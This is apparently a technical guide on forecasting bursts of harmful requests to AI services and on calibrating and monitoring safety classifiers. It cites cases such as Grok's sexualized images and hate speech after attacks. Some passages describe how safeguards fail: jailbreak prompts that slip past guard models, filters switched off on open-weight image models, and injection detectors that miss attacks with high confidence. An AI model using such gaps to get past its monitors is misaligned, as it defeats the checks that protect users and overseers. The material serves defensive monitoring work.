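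Anthropic's figures don't show how much the number of violations rose. The company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, ranging from warnings to bans for repeat violators. One action can follow many requests, and the count excludes violations that Anthropic missed. Claude produced only text at the time, so anyone who wanted a fake picture of a candidate would have used another service. One company's account of one election is too little evidence to assume that a service that makes images would see the same mix of violations.

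Knowing the date of an election does not tell an operator when organized abuse will begin. *Impact and Dynamics of Hate and Counter Speech Online* (Garland, Young and colleagues, 2021) studied Reconquista Germanica, a far-right group that aimed to influence the German federal election of 2017. The group formed officially two months before the vote and had been recruiting since late 2016, so an operator who began to prepare in the last week of the campaign would have been late. At its peak the group may have had around 5,000 active members, who received daily orders and usually ran several accounts each. Garland and colleagues make no causal claims about the group's effect on public debate, so the case is better evidence about the timing of a burst than about its size.

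Some elections also come at short notice. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Anthropic's model Claude had training data only up to April and could not give the new date accurately. Anthropic responded with clearer notices about how recent Claude's knowledge was.

### Launches and the developer's choices

A developer knows when it will launch a product and much of what the product will make possible. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can therefore foresee some of the misuse, and that their choices affect how much of it occurs.

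Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model on its own servers. The company reported that it had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, so anyone could download and change the model. Its training data included a substantial amount of sexual material, and users could easily switch off its filter. Within months, communities had formed to make intimate images of people without their consent. DreamBooth, a tool that appeared in September, made this easier because it could teach the model a person's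 appearance from three to five photographs.

The comparison supports the argument, but it can't separate the effects of each choice because the two releases differed in training data, filters and access. Much of the misuse also grew too slowly to count as a burst. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline, a US service for reporting child sexual exploitation, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports came one to two years after Stable Diffusion's release and also covered material such as grooming guides. Better detection or more diligent reporting could account for part of the rise. The history is stronger evidence that launch choices affect the long-run level of misuse than that they cause a surge within days.

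More recent data suggest that misuse is concentrated in a few products. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models by searching for their names on Reddit. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 40% of the results in forums for sexual content but 16% in general forums. They use all sexual content as a proxy for images made without consent, so the figures are indirect evidence of misuse.

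The link between a feature and a burst is clearer in Grok's case, and there were warnings. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025, seven months before the surge, that Grok would digitally undress women in public on X. An even earlier Grok image tool lacked most of the industry's usual guardrails, and a flood of offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities followed, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. ChatGPT, by contrast, declined to put real people into sexualized clothing when Bloomberg's journalists tested it in January 2026.

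Someone reviewing the edit button before its launch could therefore have predicted what users would ask for, but the scale would have been much harder to predict. The ability had existed in some form since May without a comparable surge, and the steepest rise came after Musk's own post on 31 December. Hindsight may also make surges seem more predictable than they were, since researchers and journalists write about the launches that went wrong. Without a count of similar launches that caused no trouble, nobody can say how often such a warning would be a false alarm.

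A change in another company's rules can also send users elsewhere. Civitai, a site where people share image models, removed models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), an analysis of 282,154 posts on the message board 4chan, found that mentions of tools and other resources for making intimate images without consent briefly spiked in July and August. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that users were looking for replacements. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models in these posts, so such demand could also reach general-purpose chatbots. An operator that tracks only its own launches would miss this cause of a burst.

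### Attacks and other shocks

Only a few people know in advance when a terrorist attack will happen or when most new jailbreak prompts will appear. But after an attack, an operator might be able to forecast harmful requests over the next few days. Two studies of hate speech test how regular the response to attacks is.

In *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018) followed Twitter and Reddit from January 2016 to August 2017. They selected 13 attacks, classing eight as Islamist terrorism and five as Islamophobic. Their data consisted of 107 million tweets and 45 million Reddit messages containing terms used in hate speech, in arguments against it or in comments about it.

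For each term, the researchers estimated how often people would have used it in the week after an attack if the attack had not happened. They based this counterfactual on the 11 weeks before the attack, the same period a year earlier and another 12-week stretch from a different part of the data. They also used series that the attacks did not seem to affect, such as the daily number of news articles. The effect is then:

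effect in percent = 100 × (actual use − expected use) / expected use

Both quantities are totals over the seven days after the attack. The counterfactual matters because hate speech can rise without any particular event. *Hate begets Hate* (Mathew, Illendula and colleagues, 2019) found that it rose steadily over nearly two years on Gab, a social network with very loose moderation. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that the sexual share of 4,847 public requests for AI content on Civitai also rose steadily over 14 months. An analyst who only compared the weeks before and after an event could mistake part of such a trend for a burst.

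After Islamist attacks, Olteanu and colleagues estimated these average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Kind of speech | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against Muslims | +3.0 (1.7 to 4.4) | +2.9 (2.4 to 3.3) |
| Calls for violence and intimidation against Muslims and Arabs | +10.1 (1.4 to 18.9) | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) |
| Speech against hate | +1.8 (0.7 to 3.0) | +2.9 (2.4 to 3.4) |

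The method shrinks the effects, so they look small for attacks that dominated the news. Some terms were so rare that the model could predict negative use, so the researchers added 1,000 to every daily count before they calculated the effect. If a term's use doubled from 50 times a day before an attack to 100 afterward, the formula would give 50/1,050, or 4.8%. An operator therefore can't read the +3.0 as a 3% rise in hate speech, let alone as a forecast of prevalence. The added constant also complicates comparisons between rows, because it shrinks the effect more for rare terms than for common ones.

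The direction of the results is still informative. The most severe speech seems to have risen more than milder insults, which would break the label-shift assumption by changing the mix within the harmful class. Speech against hate also rose, and a weak classifier could flag it by mistake because it uses many of the same words. An earlier study of tweets after the Paris attacks of November 2015 found that 21.5% attacked Islam or Muslims and 55.6% defended them. A terrorist attack can thus be followed by bursts A and B together, with the harmless part larger than the harmful one.

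Islamophobic attacks had no consistent effect on severe hate speech against Muslims and Arabs. It rose on both Reddit and Twitter after the attack in Finsbury Park, London, in June 2017, but fell on both after a shooting in Olathe, Kansas. On average across the attacks, it increased on Reddit but not on Twitter. There were only five attacks, and the one in Portland came four days after the Manchester Arena bombing, so the measurement weeks for those two events overlap. Because platforms delete hateful posts, Olteanu and colleagues are more confident in the increases than in the decreases.

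Scharwächter and Müller (2020) object in *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* that the counterfactual method suits a single controlled intervention, not a series of uncontrolled attacks. They regard the earlier averages as exploratory because no significance test supports them. The intervals in the table only partly address this. They could be too narrow, because terms that rise together after the same attack are not independent evidence.

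Their own test covers only whether a surge occurs, not how large it is. They used data on 17 Islamist attacks in Western Europe and North America between 2015 and 2017, each with at least ten people wounded, and daily counts of three terms on Twitter. For each term, they counted how many attacks were followed within a week by an unusually busy day. They repeated this for 32 definitions of "unusually busy" and compared the results with 10,000 random rearrangements of the attack dates.

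The hashtag #stopislam passed the test, with a p-value of 0.032. About 90% of attacks were followed by a day among its busiest 15%, and about 60% by a day among its busiest 5%. The test covers eight days, counting the day of the attack. If busy days were scattered independently, a period that long would include at least one day from the top 5% by chance with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and at least one from the top 15% with probability 73%. Busy days tend to cluster, which would make the true baselines somewhat lower. An attack thus raised the chance of a day in the busiest 5% from about a third to about 60%.

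The other two terms did not pass, with p-values of 0.21 for "kafir", an Arabic word for non-believer that is common in jihadist hate speech, and 0.36 for #notinmyname, which many Muslims used to condemn attacks. The second result seems to conflict with the rise in speech against hate that Olteanu and colleagues found, but they tracked many terms, and a single hashtag can go out of fashion. #notinmyname appeared to peak after attacks only until July 2016. Even #stopislam is an imperfect measure of hate, since many people used it to condemn the hashtag itself. Scharwächter and Müller therefore treat a spike as a sign that hate speech was present, not as a measure of how much there was.

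The response to an attack seems to be short. Olteanu and colleagues cite a study which found that related messages spread for less than two days after an attack in Britain, and they chose a one-week window to capture most of the effect. Scharwächter and Müller got the same results with windows of four to eight days. From nine days on, their main test no longer found a significant link for #stopislam, and at 16 days none of their tests did. We would expect this pattern if the reaction is brief, because a longer window adds quiet days on which a peak could occur by chance.

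Grok's surge lasted longer and eased after X imposed restrictions. Surges after launches may generally last longer than surges after attacks, because attention to an attack fades by itself while a new feature remains available. However, this comparison includes only one launch, which is too little evidence to establish a pattern.

### From public posts to private requests

The studies of attacks measured what people wrote for others to read, but most requests to a chatbot have no audience. Someone who posts an angry hashtag after an attack may have no reason to ask a chatbot for anything, and someone who wants practical help with violence has good reason not to post about it. Anthropic makes a related point about elections, that because people mostly use Claude one-on-one, harmful content has less chance to spread than on a social network that recommends posts to other users.

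Grok's X account is an intermediate case, since users sent requests to an AI system but did so in public. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. Other users could see the request and the picture, then copy the wording. This may have helped the surge grow so quickly. Users of a private chatbot could copy each other's requests only if they shared their prompts elsewhere.

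Privacy can also allow worse content. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that people could get far more explicit images from Grok's app and website than from its X account, including full nudity and sexual acts. Conger and colleagues note that X's new restrictions did not cover the app or the website. Users may therefore have moved there, which would appear as a decline in the public record.

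Findings about when posts surge probably apply to chatbot requests better than findings about how large the surges are. The same news reaches people who post and people who use chatbots, so a day of heavy posting about an attack is likely to bring many chatbot questions about it too. None of the studies of attacks measured private requests, so it is unknown how many of those questions would be harmful. An operator could find out by applying the counterfactual method to its own logs of requests after past attacks.

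### Preparing without knowing the size

A forecast of a burst's topic and rough timing can help with staffing even if it doesn't give the burst's size. If harmful requests on the invented service doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 and the total stayed the same, flags would rise by 15%, from 58,950 to 67,900. The million harmless questions in burst B raised flags by 85%. The reviewers' workload can therefore depend more on how many people ask about a sensitive topic than on how many of them mean harm, and the number of people asking is easier to forecast. The operator can schedule extra reviewers before an election or a launch. After an attack, it needs people on call, since the peak may pass within two days.

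The operator can also collect and label examples beforehand. Before and during the elections of 2024, Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of tests with outside policy experts, who tried to get Claude to break its election rules. Anthropic tested regularly ahead of votes in several countries and checked Claude's responses to misinformation daily during the US election period. Before a launch, staff can write the requests that a new feature makes possible and check how the classifier scores them. They could use requests from earlier attacks in the same way to prepare for the next one, although names, places and slogans will differ.

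A review on a fixed date after a launch would limit the damage from a bad forecast. Eight days passed between Musk's post and X's first restriction on image creation. By the Times's estimate, Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day during the surge. A review two days after the edit button's release, with authority to withdraw the button, would not have depended on anyone predicting that number.

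Changing scores or thresholds based on a forecast is riskier than adding reviewers. If the operator raised scores in advance and the burst didn't come, those scores would overstate the risk of every request. Wrongly blocking thousands of users would do far more harm than leaving extra reviewers with little to do for a week. The operator can't use even the best-supported link, between attacks and #stopislam, to calculate the new prevalence of harmful requests on its own service. It has to estimate that from live traffic once the burst has begun.

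## Measuring calibration before a burst

To interpret a score during a burst, an operator must know the odds of harm at that score before the burst, because the prior-odds correction starts from those odds. The operator can measure them on quiet days by sampling the service's own traffic, asking people to label the sample and comparing the labels with the scores.

### Drawing and labeling the sample

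Suppose reviewers at the invented service can label 10,000 requests from a quiet day. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 59 flagged requests and 10 harmful ones, too few to estimate what share of requests at each score are harmful. The operator can pick more requests with high scores, for example 4,000 of the 58,950 flagged requests and 6,000 of the 9,941,050 others. The operator must then weight each label by the number of requests it represents, about 15 for a flagged request and 1,657 for an unflagged one.

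This sample would give the false-positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points. Recall is much harder to estimate, because only one unflagged request in 9,941 is harmful and the 6,000 labeled ones will probably include none. If reviewers find none, the true rate of harmful requests among unflagged traffic could still be as high as about 3 in 6,000, at 95% confidence. That would mean almost 5,000 missed requests a day and a recall of 64%. A sample of 100,000 unflagged requests would include about ten harmful ones and narrow the estimate of recall to roughly 83% to 95%.

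A language model could do most of that labeling, but even a low error rate would ruin the estimate. If it wrongly marked 0.1% of benign requests as harmful, it would add 100 false cases to the ten real ones. Actual error rates can be far higher. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) tested several language models as judges on 1,000 answers from a public dataset, and GPT-5 marked 41% of the answers labeled safe as unsafe. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found much better agreement when two newer models relabeled 150 items from six datasets. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. On the Aegis dataset it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91, so some of these disagreements may be about what counts as unsafe. People should at least check every request that a model marks as harmful, using the service's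 own policy.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Once the labels are ready, the operator sorts the requests into bins by score and calculates the share of harmful requests in each bin. The operator then plots each bin's share against its average score to get the calibration curve. If the classifier is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the average distance between score and observed share, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

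ECE = sum over bins of (share of requests in bin × |average score − share harmful|)

Here is a small example with 100 labeled requests:

| Illustration: score | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8%.

Many studies calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the classifier's confidence in its verdict instead of its score for harm. A request scored 0.10 is then treated as benign with 90% confidence and put in the same bin as a request scored 0.90, so errors in low and high scores can cancel out. An operator that needs the probability of harm should bin requests by the score itself.

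The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its label, where harmful counts as 1 and benign as 0. In the example, a harmful request scored 0.60 contributes 0.16 and a benign one contributes 0.36. The average over all 100 requests is 0.096. If the operator replaced the two scores with the observed shares, 0.05 and 0.40, the ECE would fall to zero but the Brier score only to 0.086. The remaining 0.086 is there because the classifier gives harmful and benign requests in the same bin the same score, and recalibration can't separate them.

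### Errors that the average hides

Both measures can look excellent on live traffic when the scores that matter are badly wrong. Suppose that the invented classifier turned out to have these results on a quiet day:

| Illustration: requests | Number | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 9,941,050 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged, lower scores | 50,000 | 0.30 | 2,500 | 5% |
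| Flagged, higher scores | 8,950 | 0.90 | 6,500 | 73% |

The ECE is 0.14%, because the unflagged requests make up 99.4% of the total and their scores are almost exactly right. But among flagged requests, the average gap between the score and the actual rate of harm is 24 percentage points. During burst A, an operator who trusted the scores would take a score of 0.30 to mean an 81% chance of harm, when the true chance would be 35%. The Brier score has the same weakness, since a classifier that scored every request zero would have a Brier score of 0.001.

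*TCE* (2023), which proposes a measure based on statistical tests, found this problem in public datasets with few positive cases. Most predictions fell into a single bin, so ECE mostly compared the average score with the overall share of positives. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) therefore proposes a version of ECE for imbalanced data. Another option is the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests it may suit safety applications but warns it is unreliable when bins contain few cases.

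For the hypothetical service, it is better to fix the bin edges by score, with several bins above the flagging threshold, and to report the error among flagged requests separately. Ten bins with equal numbers of requests would not help, because the top bin would hold a million requests, fewer than 6% of them flagged.

Some researchers calculate calibration error on harmful cases alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) did this for detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of the model that reads it. One detector, Prompt-Guard-2, had a calibration error of 0.062 on all inputs in a test and 0.907 on the attacks among them. The second figure shows that the detector missed attacks with high confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. If exactly 30% of the requests scored 0.30 are harmful, that score is well calibrated, yet it looks 0.70 too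 low when only the harmful requests are counted. Comparing scores with labels in bins that contain both harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem.

### Separate curves for categories and languages

Errors can also cancel out between categories of harm that share a score, such as fraud and weapons. Each category therefore needs its own calibration curve, or the score will understate the risk when a burst consists mainly of the more dangerous category.

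Language can have a similar effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guard models can learn to give text a higher harm score just because it is in a non-Latin script. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a study of general text classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people, recommends calibrating a separate threshold for each language, never on pooled data. It warns that this relies on identifying the language correctly, which is harder for languages with little training data.

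Separate calibration curves for each category and language need many more labels than a single curve. If 30 of 100 labeled requests in a bin are harmful, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 22% to 40%. Even at that precision, ten categories in five languages, with five bins each, would need 25,000 labels. The operator could start with the categories and languages most likely to surge, such as election requests in a country about to vote, and combine the rest until it has enough labels.

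### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard on users' prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on models' responses. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Several models were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

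Calibration was often worse on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards. On a set of jailbreak prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. Its ECE on HarmBench's plain prompts was 6.3%.

Overconfidence can explain only part of WildGuard's 34.9% ECE. If every jailbreak prompt in the set is harmful, as every plain one is, an F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard missed about 13% of them. Those misses can add at most 13 points to the ECE. The rest must come from prompts it flagged correctly with scores well below 1. On a test set with no benign prompts, any score below 1 adds to the calibration error, even if it would be well calibrated on mixed traffic.

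A classifier's calibration also varies with the model it guards. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. The groups with the lowest and highest ECE each had only about 60 responses, so part of the difference may be chance.

By 2026, researchers were comparing guard models with general-purpose language models. Hu took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets and gave the same items to six general-purpose models and four guard models. The comparison below leaves out one dataset, on everyday moral judgments, because guard models are not meant for it.

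| Model in Hu's test | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

The guard models were better calibrated than the general-purpose average, but two of them missed a third or more of the harmful items. WildGuard and Aegis may have had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the datasets. Good calibration didn't guarantee good decisions. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, 0.127 across all seven datasets, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

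A different training method can improve calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to judge whether a text is more likely as an example of safe or of unsafe content. Its average ECE was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking. The method assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when it turns this comparison into a probability, so without a correction its scores would be far too high on live traffic, where unsafe texts are rarer.

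ProbGuard estimates a different probability, the chance that the main model's answer will be unsafe, given only its first few words. Huang and colleagues had the main model complete each partial answer 16 times and used a separate judge model to calculate the share of unsafe completions. They trained ProbGuard to predict that share from the probabilities that the main model gave to possible next words. They then compared it with 13 other methods, using three main models and three datasets. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. On average, its ECE was 71.9% lower than that of the best competing method.

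These results don't show that ProbGuard's scores would match the frequency of harm in live traffic. The test targets came from sampled completions, the kind of target ProbGuard was trained on, while most competing methods were trained to predict something else. A harmful request that the main model usually refuses would also get a low score. That makes the score useful for deciding when to stop an answer, but a poor measure of how many users make harmful requests.

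### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

An operator can often improve calibration without retraining the classifier. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature. Temperatures above 1 reduce overconfidence by moving scores toward 0.50. With a temperature of 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. The order of the scores stays the same, so the operator can keep the same decisions by applying the same scaling to the threshold.

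Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.198 to 0.035. Liu and colleagues got smaller gains when they fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on others. A temperature fitted on 450 prompts from elsewhere lowered Llama-Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on only 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 19.9%.

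Temperature scaling therefore needs labeled examples from the traffic the operator will use it on. It also needs scores that vary. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature cut the ECE of a guard model that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. For a guard model that reasons before its verdict, 99.8% of scores were practically zero or one, which left almost no range for tuning a threshold.

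A temperature fitted on a balanced dataset could badly distort the scores on live traffic. At a temperature of 2.7, the lowest that Hu found, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.07. If the invented classifier scored all 10 million requests 0.001, its scores would correctly predict 10,000 harmful requests before the change and about 720,000 after it. The operator should fit the temperature on its own weighted sample. It can also use Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the log-odds and so moves all the scores up or down as well as changing their spread.

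Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The operator gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. For each real request, the operator then divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires access to the model's probabilities and to the instructions it receives with each request.

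Contextual calibration reduced the average ECE on users' prompts for five of the six guard models that Liu and colleagues tested. Llama-Guard2's fell from 22.9% to 20.0%, but WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard had given the empty input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplied the odds of harm for every prompt by 199. This nearly eliminated WildGuard's ECE on the two datasets with only harmful prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on one where most prompts were safe. At the hypothetical service, the same factor would turn a score of 0.005 into 0.50.

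For most guard models, contextual calibration made the scores for responses worse, while temperature scaling usually helped. Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from a batch of unlabeled requests. It increased the average error on prompts for all six models, perhaps because the share of unsafe prompts varied so much between datasets. A burst also changes that share, so batch calibration could treat a real rise in harm as bias.

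Developers can also build calibration into training. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decides only when it is confident enough and passes other cases to a person or a stronger model. With the confidence threshold set on development data, adding a calibration step to training raised the share of unfamiliar test cases the model handled itself from about two-fifths to about three-quarters.

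### Why public test results do not transfer

Public test sets contain a far higher share of harmful items than live traffic. ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, had the lowest share of unsafe items among the prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used. Even so, 12.7% of its test prompts were unsafe, 127 times the invented service's prevalence. Scores calibrated on ToxicChat would therefore greatly overstate the risk on the service's quiet day.

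At the error rates in Hu's table, WildGuard would have a precision of 87% on a balanced set and 0.7% when 0.1% of requests are harmful. The 0.7% figure is probably too low for real traffic, because some of the benign test items were designed to resemble harmful ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes the same problem for deepfake defenses. It recommends estimating error rates on benign cases from a system's own traffic, or adjusting them to match that traffic, and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

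Prevalence can change which model is best. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of benign items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice until about 16% of items are harmful, and Qwen is better above that. Public datasets are useful for comparing models on kinds of harm that are too rare to sample, but the operator should calculate the expected harm from each model's errors at its own prevalence.

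### What to store

The operator should keep the labeled requests with their scores, weights, categories and languages, and record the versions of the classifier and the policy. It should store scores for harmful and benign requests separately, because later estimates of prevalence depend on how each class normally scores. It is also worth keeping a larger, fixed random sample of unlabeled scores to compare with live traffic.

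An operator that stores only the scores, and not the prompts, could mistake a language model update for a burst. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes like the one Anthropic uses as a first stage. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model but left the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the first nine comparisons, rescoring stored benign prompts and resetting the threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target without new labels.

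Recall and the false-positive rate also need intervals. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports one false positive among 238 benign items, a rate of 0.42% with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 2.34%. On the invented service, that interval would allow anything from 7,000 to 234,000 false flags a day. With labels for 4,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged requests, the service could store a much more useful record:

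| Illustration: quiet-day record | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 83% to 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.50% | 0.49% to 0.51% |
| Prevalence | 0.10% | 0.09% to 0.11% |

The prevalence must come from the same period and policy as the calibration curve, because the prior-odds correction uses the two together.

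## Detecting a burst in live traffic

A safety classifier scores each request as it arrives, but people need hours or days to label requests. An operator therefore has to detect a burst from scores and flags alone, and use labels afterward to find its cause. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general procedure. The operator chooses a quantity to monitor, such as the share of requests flagged, and estimates how it varies in normal traffic. A detection statistic combines the values observed so far, and an alarm sounds the first time the statistic passes a limit. A lower limit catches bursts sooner but causes more false alarms.

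### The flag rate

On the invented service's quiet day, the classifier flags 0.59% of requests. During burst A, when prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, it flags 1.40%. The operator can compare this difference with the standard error, the typical random error in a rate measured on a sample of a given size. Among 2,300 requests, we would expect about 14 flags on the quiet day, with a standard error of 3.7 flags, and about 32 during the burst. The difference is about five standard errors, and at 116 requests a second, the operator can detect it in about 20 seconds.

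Counts as small as 14 don't follow a bell curve closely, so chance produces a rise of five standard errors more often than the once in 3.5 million checks that a bell curve would give. The chance of 32 or more flags among 2,300 quiet-day requests is about one in 70,000. A day has 4,320 periods of 20 seconds, so the operator would get a false alarm roughly every 16 days. With one-minute counts and the same limit of five standard errors, false alarms would fall to about two a year. Burst A would produce 97 flags in its first full minute, above the limit of 73.

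These figures assume that requests are independent. Xie argues that this assumption rarely holds for language models, because people write follow-up requests that depend on earlier answers. If flags came in groups of four from the same conversation, the standard error would double, and an apparent rise of five standard errors would be a rise of only 2.5. Measuring the variation from the service's own past counts is safer than calculating it from a formula.

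### Daily cycles and small rises

The flag rate also changes with the hour and the day of the week, as students, office workers and users in different countries come and go. The operator can remove these cycles by comparing each minute with the same minute in previous weeks, leaving out weeks with known bursts. It then divides the difference by the usual spread for that time. A control chart plots the result and sounds an alarm when a single value passes the limit.

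A chart that considers one minute at a time can miss a small rise that lasts. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *z* − *k*)

Here, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the latest count exceeds its expected value. The allowance *k*, often 0.5, keeps the sum near zero in normal traffic. Suppose harmful requests on the invented service double to 0.2% of traffic. Flags rise from 41 to 47 a minute, an increase of less than one standard deviation, so no single minute looks unusual. But the CUSUM grows by about 0.47 a minute and passes a limit of 10 after roughly 21 minutes. At that limit, false alarms would come about every 98 days, according to a standard approximation that assumes independent, bell-shaped counts. A limit of 5 would halve the delay but produce a false alarm about every 16 hours.

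Removing the cycles matters even more for a CUSUM than for a control chart, because a CUSUM also accumulates small errors in the expected value. If the service's flag rate normally rose to 0.7% late at night and the operator compared it with the daily average, the CUSUM would pass a limit of 10 within about 15 minutes, and this would happen every night. The operator should also run a second sum to detect unexpected falls in the flag rate, since a faulty update could make the classifier miss harmful requests.

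### A severe category hidden in the total

Some dangerous bursts barely change the total number of flags. Suppose that requests in one severe category, such as help with making a nerve agent, rise from 10 to 100 a day. The classifier flags 81 of the 90 extra requests. But the number of false flags varies by about 223 from day to day, so 81 more flags would not stand out in the daily total. Even if the higher rate continued, the extra flags would take about six months to reach five standard errors.

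The operator can detect this burst by counting only high scores for that category. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 60% of the category's requests and only one in 100,000 of all other requests. The daily count would rise from 106 to 160, a rise of about five standard deviations.

A second-stage classifier that identifies the category would work even better. If it confirmed 95% of the flagged requests in this category and wrongly added about 20 others a day, the count would rise from about 29 a day to 106, or 14 standard deviations. The rise would pass five standard deviations within about three hours. Lower recall at the stricter threshold is acceptable because the operator uses the count only to detect the burst. The usual threshold still determines which requests to block or review.

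### Comparing all the scores

The flag rate depends only on whether each request's score passed the threshold, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses the whole distribution of scores. For every possible score, the operator calculates the share of recent requests at or below it and the corresponding share in a reference sample from quiet days. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any score. It can reveal a change entirely below the flagging threshold, such as many requests scoring 0.10 instead of 0.01.

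However, the KS statistic is slow to detect a rise in something rare. In burst A, an extra 0.9% of traffic is harmful, so the true difference between the two distributions can't exceed 0.009. Random variation in a window of 100 requests is about ten times as large. Even with a perfect reference, a conventional test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 23,000 requests, or more than three minutes of traffic.

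In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested KS detectors in 800 configurations, which combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each test stream began with 500 benign prompts, then switched to 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish or jailbreak prompts from public collections. Leong set each alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

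In 86.8% of configurations, the detector sounded its first alarm at or after the switch and sounded none on a matching stream without a switch. The mean delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100. The detector eventually sounded an alarm on every shifted stream, so the remaining 13.2% of configurations failed only because of false alarms before the switch, on the matching stream, or both.

The detection delay varied with both the classifier and the shift. With DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned to detect harmful prompts, detecting the paraphrases took an average of 28 requests and detecting the Singlish took 32. With Llama Guard 3, the averages were 70 and 94. An operator that replaces its classifier should therefore measure the delay again.

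These results are weak evidence about burst A. The shifts raised the share of harmful prompts from almost none to nearly all, whereas burst A raises it from 0.1% to 1%. In one kind of shift, the software also cut long prompts after 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised alarms, which shows how readily it responds to a change in style or topic.

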